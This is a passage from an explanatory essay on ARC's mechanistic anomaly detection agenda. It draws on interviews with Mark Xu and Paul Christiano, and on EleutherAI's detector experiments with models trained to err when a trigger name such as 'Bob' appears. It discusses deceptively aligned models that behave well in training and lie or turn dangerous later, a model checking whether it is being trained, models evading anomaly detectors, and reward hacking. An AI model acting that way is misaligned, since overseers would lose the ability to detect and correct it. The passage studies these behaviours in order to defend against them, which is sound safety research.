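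His second reason concerns the vault discussed earlier. The test with two sensors requires that the camera and the scale can each report a diamond without both doing so, and a real probability distribution can't allow that. He also had a third reason but had forgotten it.

A heuristic estimator has its own weakness, which is that somebody can choose what to show it. Let $h(n)$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to a hash function, whose outputs look like coin tosses, and estimate

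$$\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{h(n)}{n^{1.5}}$$

With no other information, the estimate is 0. But someone can point out that $h(2)$, $h(7)$ and $h(9)$ are all $+1$ and leave out the negative terms. Reporting every positive term and no others would raise the estimate to about 1.3 on average. Xu considered having two people search, one for arguments that raise the estimate and one for arguments that lower it, but arguments on one side may be much easier to find.

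Xu preferred to show the estimator everything the searcher looked at, including what the searcher threw away. Before anyone looks, each term is as likely to be negative as positive, so looking can't mislead on average. Filan pointed out that if an AI does the searching, people need a trustworthy AI to build the tool that tells them whether an AI is trustworthy, and he thought this might be a vicious circle or a way to bootstrap. Xu didn't know how it would turn out.

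### The interview and the post

Alignment Research Center (ARC) had published the idea eight months earlier, in a post it described as informal and "not a polished product intended to be understandable to many people". The post's example of deceptive alignment is a model that wants paperclips, predicts videos accurately to survive training, and later lies to help a robot rebellion. ARC hoped that different mechanisms would produce the honest and dishonest answers. The post doesn't include the date check. Filan's question led to that example, which illustrates ARC's hope with a program that can be explained in three lines.

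The post is more exact about the detector. If a diamond can appear safe for $N$ separate reasons with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, a set $S$ of them is "plausibly good" when

$$\sum_{k\in S}p_k\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k$$

The detector scores a new case by the smallest share of it that any such set explains. Xu's 99.9% corresponds to $\varepsilon=0.001$. The post adds that $\varepsilon$ must be larger than the total probability of tampering and other bad reasons in training, a condition Xu didn't mention. It also says that shutting a system down after an alarm may not be enough when the stakes are high, and that ARC had mostly set aside the idea of two sensors until it knew more about explanations.

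The interview also leaves out most of the post's suggestions for experiments. In one suggested experiment, an attacker trains a model to behave normally unless a hidden trigger appears, and a defender who committed to a method beforehand has to spot the inputs that contain the trigger. Xu told Filan that he wasn't very aware of experimental work. He also thought progress would be hard to measure, because there were already fairly strong baselines that didn't do what ARC wanted.

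### Alice, Bob and the detectors

The research group EleutherAI has since run experiments of this kind. Its first paper on them, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (December 2023), introduced models that answer questions correctly unless the prompt contains the word "Bob", in which case they make systematic errors. A detector identified the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 94%, meaning it had a 94% chance of scoring a random anomalous example higher than a random normal one. Guessing would give 50%.

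But a detector could do well by noticing that the name "Alice" was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder by using 16 names to signal correct answers and 16 to signal answers from a faulty rule of thumb. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with 4 of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 other names of each kind, so the names in the normal examples were also new to the detectors.

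Many of the detectors work like the widget factory example, with a network's activations as the measurements. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an example lies from the average relative to how much normal examples vary. Others estimate how the answer would change if someone altered parts of the network.

| Questions | Mistral 7B, average AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
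| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.52 |

On arithmetic, the detectors mostly coped with the kind of harmless novelty in Xu's example of larger numbers. On other subjects they were unreliable, and on Llama they were close to guessing. Llama hadn't learned to treat the two kinds of name differently in the questions about hemispheres, so there was nothing to find. It had learned to for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still missed it. (The population questions were an especially severe test, because the right answer for Alice was always "true" in the easy set and never in the hard one. But the detectors coped with this on Mistral.)

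Averaged over all subjects, the best detector fitted only to normal examples scored 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. A detector that could also study the unlabelled test examples as a batch scored 0.94 and 0.79. The first two scores matter more for a system like the one that waits for day 50, because people have to catch it the first time. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also reports that EleutherAI's more mechanistic methods didn't consistently beat those that look only at activations. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging, since a model can develop odd behaviour that matters but that these methods don't reliably detect, and made the work a lower priority.

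These detectors measure whether a network's state is unusual. None uses a heuristic argument or any other account of why the network answers correctly, so none can check whether that account still holds. The results are good evidence against relying on simple substitutes, since the models were small and the triggers were plain names in the prompt. They provide little evidence about ARC's proposal, because ARC had no algorithm to test.

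Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was that "we just get nothing", and gave one chance in seven that everything would work roughly as planned within about five years. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC's 2026 overview of its work, marks only one ingredient "optional", and that is mechanistic anomaly detection. The overview says that the method would cure deceptive alignment if it worked, but that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Many others at ARC remain optimistic, but the idea is mostly on hold while they work on explaining why models perform well.

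## Christiano's interviews with Dwarkesh Patel, October 2023 and November 2026

Three months after Xu's interview, Christiano spent about 48 minutes of a longer conversation with Patel on what it would mean to explain why a model behaves as it does. He began with mechanistic interpretability, where an explanation of a network is informally considered good if people can understand it. Christiano liked this work but wasn't sure the standard would work for very large models, whose concepts people may not recognise. ARC wanted a more exact standard.

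ARC's 2022 paper starts from mathematics and reaches the same idea through examples like the twin primes. The interview starts with interpretability, which makes the purpose easier to see but leaves the method vague. Famous open problems came up only after half an hour, because Patel asked about them. Christiano comes close to the paper's main rule only towards the end, when he says it is reasonable to treat any object as random until you notice some structure in it.

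### A proof with looser rules

Christiano's example is induction, the tendency of language models to repeat patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the model tends to predict "B". Anyone can measure this behavior by running the model, but an explanation in his sense derives it from the weights.

One step he mentions is to notice that two vectors have a large inner product and conclude that two activations will be correlated. In the simplest case, two units compute $u\cdot x$ and $v\cdot x$, where $u$ and $v$ are lists of weights and $x$ is the input. If the entries of $x$ are independent and each has variance 1, then

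$$\operatorname{Cov}(u\cdot x,\;v\cdot x)=u\cdot v$$

So a large inner product means the two units rise and fall together, and you can tell this without running the network. The next step uses this to draw a conclusion about the next layer, and so on, until the last line gives how often "B" follows, for instance 30% of the time.

A proof would have the same form, and Christiano thought the best way to picture what he wanted was as a proof without the certainty.

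ARC also hopes for an explanation about the size of the model or somewhat larger, whereas a proof that GPT-4 does induction would be far larger than GPT-4. For a single output, Christiano expected no explanation shorter than running the model. In the most optimistic plan, the explanation is a general skeleton with perhaps a trillion blanks, and a search fills them with numbers while gradient descent trains the network.

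Nobody would read the resulting explanation. Christiano sometimes paraphrased an explanation in English, as in "the model behaves well because it believes it's being trained", but he stressed that this was his own interpretation of a "giant bag of numbers". The rules for judging explanations might still be short. The foundations of mathematics take a few hundred symbols, and he hoped that ARC's estimator would also be simple, with most of the complexity in the arguments people give it.

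### What a million checks leave out

A million clean runs, like those in Xu's interview, don't show which fact inside the model was responsible for the good behaviour, so nobody knows which changes to worry about. An explanation would identify that fact, and a computer could check whether it holds in each new case. This is most useful where the model's output takes too much work for people to judge or is too confusing.

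Patel wondered whether a model could get round this by arranging its activations so that nothing looked unusual when it turned against people. It might have read ARC's papers or worked out the method for itself. Christiano replied that a mind can't arbitrarily change the actual reasons for what it does. If the model is harmless in training and dangerous afterwards, it has to "do the work of creating that difference somewhere". If it ever checks whether it is in training, that check becomes part of the explanation, like the date in Xu's example.

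The first half of this reply is hard to dispute. A network's behaviour comes from its weights and inputs, so a difference in behaviour must have a cause. The second half assumes that the search has found that cause. An explanation that accounts for the good behaviour but misses the step where the model decides to be good would raise no alarm. Whether the reply holds therefore depends on how hard it is to find the right explanation.

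### Is the reason as easy to find as the network?

Christiano's central bet was that finding an explanation is about as hard as finding the network. He acknowledged that most people have a strong intuition that finding the network is easier, and called his own reasons "pretty conjectural".

Christiano pointed out that people who write code usually know why it works, so finding the code and finding the reason take about the same effort. Machine learning looks different, but the two searches have had far from equal resources. Gradient descent uses an enormous amount of computation to find a model, and then a person looks at some neurons. Nobody has run a comparable search for explanations, because nobody has defined what to search for.

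Patel objected that explanations tend to be rigid, and that you can't find the laws of physics by gradually improving bad ones. Christiano sympathised, but said that the same objection applies to GPT-4 learning to reason logically. If gradient descent can fit rigid rules into a smooth space of weights, a search for explanations might do the same.

The comparison with programming is weaker than it looks because a programmer chooses code by thinking about why it would work, whereas gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss. The point about unequal resources is stronger, but it only shows that people have little evidence either way.

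Christiano also narrowed the task by leaving some things unexplained. If two shapes happen to mesh, you can check that they do, and there may be nothing more to explain. Likewise, a large network can get a billion answers right by coincidence, because it has so many parameters to adjust.

A rough count bears this out. Take a network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, and suppose that every setting of the parameters gives random answers to $N$ yes-or-no questions. The expected number of settings that get every question right is

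$$2^{16\times 10^{9}}\times 2^{-N}$$

For a billion questions, the expected number is $2^{15\times10^9}$, so a vast number of settings would pass by luck. But if the questions are all possible 1,000-bit inputs, then $N=2^{1000}$ and the expected number is practically zero. A network that passes that test must have a reason for its success, and ARC wants to explain cases like this.

### Barack Obama and Isaac Newton

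David Matolcsi joined ARC the month of this interview and left in January 2025, having become very sceptical of its plans. His main worry was about facts that a model simply picks up from its data. When GPT-2 reads "Barack", it continues with "Obama". The reason is in American history, not in the network, so an explanation of the model has to take that fact as given. But if the explanation can also take as given that the model behaves nicely when people ask it to, it is useless for safety. Matolcsi didn't know how to separate what an explanation may assume from what it has to explain.

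He gave the example of a model that knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation of its behaviour would be better if it derived both facts from gravity. A search that rewards better explanations might therefore start rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned. It could use far more computation than training did and still run out of computation before it reached anything to do with deception, in which case the two searches would not be matched.

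One defender of the plan replied that gradient descent already determines which facts to memorise and which to derive, without explicit instructions, and that the search for explanations only has to do the same. Matolcsi thought a preference for simple models that fit the data might well produce a capable model, but he still saw no reason why it would also bring out a hidden motive that adds nothing to performance. Another ARC researcher at first hoped to postpone the problem, then conceded that no realistic use of the method could avoid it.

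Christiano answered in 2026. ARC had earlier been willing to take some logical facts as given, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, but by then it wanted to explain everything that follows from computation alone. In his example, one should be able to work out from a chess-playing network that losing its queen makes it 96.2% less likely to win against a particular opponent, and do so more accurately than by playing out games.

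Only facts about outside data can still be taken as given, and ARC would prefer simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" needs very few of a model's parameters. The claim "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts wouldn't choose it.

ARC also no longer needs to decide which of a model's many details deserve an explanation. It wants one explanation $\pi$, roughly as large as the model, and an estimator

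$$G_m(X\mid\pi)$$

that uses $\pi$ and an amount of computation $m$ to answer a typical question $X$ about the model. The explanation covers the structure the model has learned, and the estimator deals with unimportant details by spending longer on them.

This would answer Matolcsi for a chess-playing network, if ARC can do it. For a model that has learned from the internet, Christiano granted that somebody still has to decide which facts about the world to include. He wants roughly the facts that the AI learned, and thinks a search could find them by trying to predict the data the AI sees. ARC has not made this its main focus. Christiano also admitted that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious, because more of the difficulty now comes at the start.

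### The Riemann hypothesis and RSA

Patel asked whether mathematicians could one day publish a probability that the Riemann hypothesis is true, rather than a proof of it. Christiano said they already had a simple argument for the hypothesis. It rules out a certain kind of hidden pattern in the primes, and there is no reason to expect such a pattern if the primes are more or less random.

There is a standard way to make this concrete. Give each whole number $n$ a sign $\lambda(n)$, which is $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, counting repeats. If the signs behave like coin tosses, the total for the numbers up to $N$ should typically be about $\sqrt N$ in size, or around a thousand for the first million. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every $\varepsilon>0$,

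$$\left|\sum_{n\le N}\lambda(n)\right|\le C_\varepsilon\,N^{1/2+\varepsilon}$$

where $C_\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on $N$. The coin-toss argument makes this believable in a few lines, but it can't rule out a pattern that nobody has noticed. The proof found with AI in November 2026 does. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay on AI companies and safety, uses the proof to show how far AI has come from the chatbots of 2024. It is a success for the coin-toss argument, though not much of a test of ARC's project, since mathematicians already found the argument convincing.

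Christiano didn't expect ARC to change mathematics much. He guessed that about 90% of the heuristic arguments mathematicians find really compelling are right, and that formalising them would mostly correct details and settle conflicts. Patel suggested using the method to estimate whether RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, is secure, but Christiano wasn't hopeful about that either. He expected the answer to be that RSA is fine unless the problem has some structure nobody has spotted, and he thought ordinary evidence about how often people find such structure would give a better estimate.

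Neural networks are unusual because people often have nothing better than heuristic arguments for checking them. People can test a suspected flaw in RSA, but after checking a model on easy cases, they may have no other way to tell whether it has gone wrong on a hard one.

### "Way lamer than it sounds"

Christiano gave ARC a 10% to 20% chance of getting explanations that work for everything it wanted, close to Xu's one in seven that July. He thought partial results were more likely. If the project failed, he thought the most likely reason was that ARC had asked for things that were incoherent or far too hard. Four people worked on the project full time, and altogether they had put in about three person-years.

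ARC's project had produced no "beautiful results" yet, and nobody had solved the open problem for which ARC had offered a prize earlier that year. Christiano said there was a good chance that a doctoral student who took up the subject would prove nothing in two years. He also thought that more people should work on mechanistic interpretability than on ARC's project. When Patel told him he was too honest to be a salesman, Christiano said this was a sort of sales pitch, because people who hear the idea think it would be the coolest thing ever and therefore impossible, so he had to persuade them that it was "way lamer than it sounds".

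### One unit without sampling

By 2026 ARC had a target it could test on simple networks. In ARC's June 2026 overview, the researcher Michael Winer, speaking for himself, states the matching sampling principle more precisely. He says the estimate should do at least as well as sampling on average over random networks of a given type, for any type of network and any degree of precision.

Take a single unit that outputs $\max(0,w\cdot x)$, where the entries of $x$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and the weights $w$ have length 1. To find its average output by sampling, you run it many times, and it takes about 3,400 runs to get the typical error down to 0.01. Alternatively, you can notice that $w\cdot x$ is itself normally distributed, with standard deviation $\lVert w\rVert$, which gives

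$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,w\cdot x)\big]=\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.40$$

This is exact and takes about as much work as one run. It gets harder with more layers, because the outputs of one layer are no longer independent or normal when they enter the next. For multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of such layers, ARC nevertheless has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling when the weights are random.

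Networks with random weights are the easy case because, as Christiano had told Patel in 2023, they do very little that needs explaining. Training adds structure, and the estimator needs advice about it. Under the plan in ARC's overview, researchers would detect each piece of structure as it appears during training and turn it into advice. The estimator would then calculate how often the model will cause a catastrophe on the inputs it will receive, and further training would lower that number.

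In 2023 Christiano mostly talked about using an explanation to flag a strange input when it arrives. The newer plan would estimate the probability of a catastrophe beforehand, even if no test has ever produced one. It needs a mathematical definition of good and bad outcomes, and a way to handle inputs from the real world, where Matolcsi's objection still applies.

Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If two neurons were correlated on 100 samples, for instance, an estimator must not assume that they are correlated in general. The rule applies to the parts of a model as well as to the whole, which is meant to stop a deceptive model from fooling the estimator by behaving well on the samples.

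### Two bets and a deadline

When Christiano returned to ARC, he said its plan rested mainly on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Matolcsi had doubted this, and the possible counterexample that worried him most was the Hadamard conjecture. It says that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with $+1$s and $-1$s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but Matolcsi and his ARC colleagues could find no simple argument for it.

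The other bet is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not too much harder than finding it. Christiano now thinks this is less likely than not. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. This is lower than most of his 2023 range, but the earlier estimate had no deadline, so the difference doesn't show that he has lost confidence.

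Matolcsi's figure was about 0%. He was nervous about saying so, and explained that with so much at stake, he would have gone back to ARC if it were any higher. The figure is therefore a better guide to why he left than to the exact odds. Christiano's case also depends on the stakes. He estimated that ARC's next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, which he considered an exceptional return for a small group. He also thought that if the plan was going to fail, there was a significant chance ARC would know within 6 to 12 months.

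### The second conversation

Patel interviewed Christiano again in November 2026, mostly about more immediate dangers. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down, and said the risk of an AI takeover in that year was nearer 10% than 1%. He wanted AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that the episode was, more than usual, a chance for Christiano to deliver an urgent message.

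None of the nine chapter titles refers to ARC's research. The last chapter, "The best plan we have is to build the plane as we fly it", takes up about 11 of the 99 minutes. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what people wanted, will help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems work out how to align superintelligence while building it. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The summary doesn't cover explanations or the matching sampling principle, so the 2023 conversation is the better introduction to the theory.

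In 2023, Patel called Christiano's timelines for AI relatively modest, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Christiano expected ARC's project to take years even if all went well. By his newer estimates, superintelligence could arrive at about the time ARC finds out whether its plan has failed.
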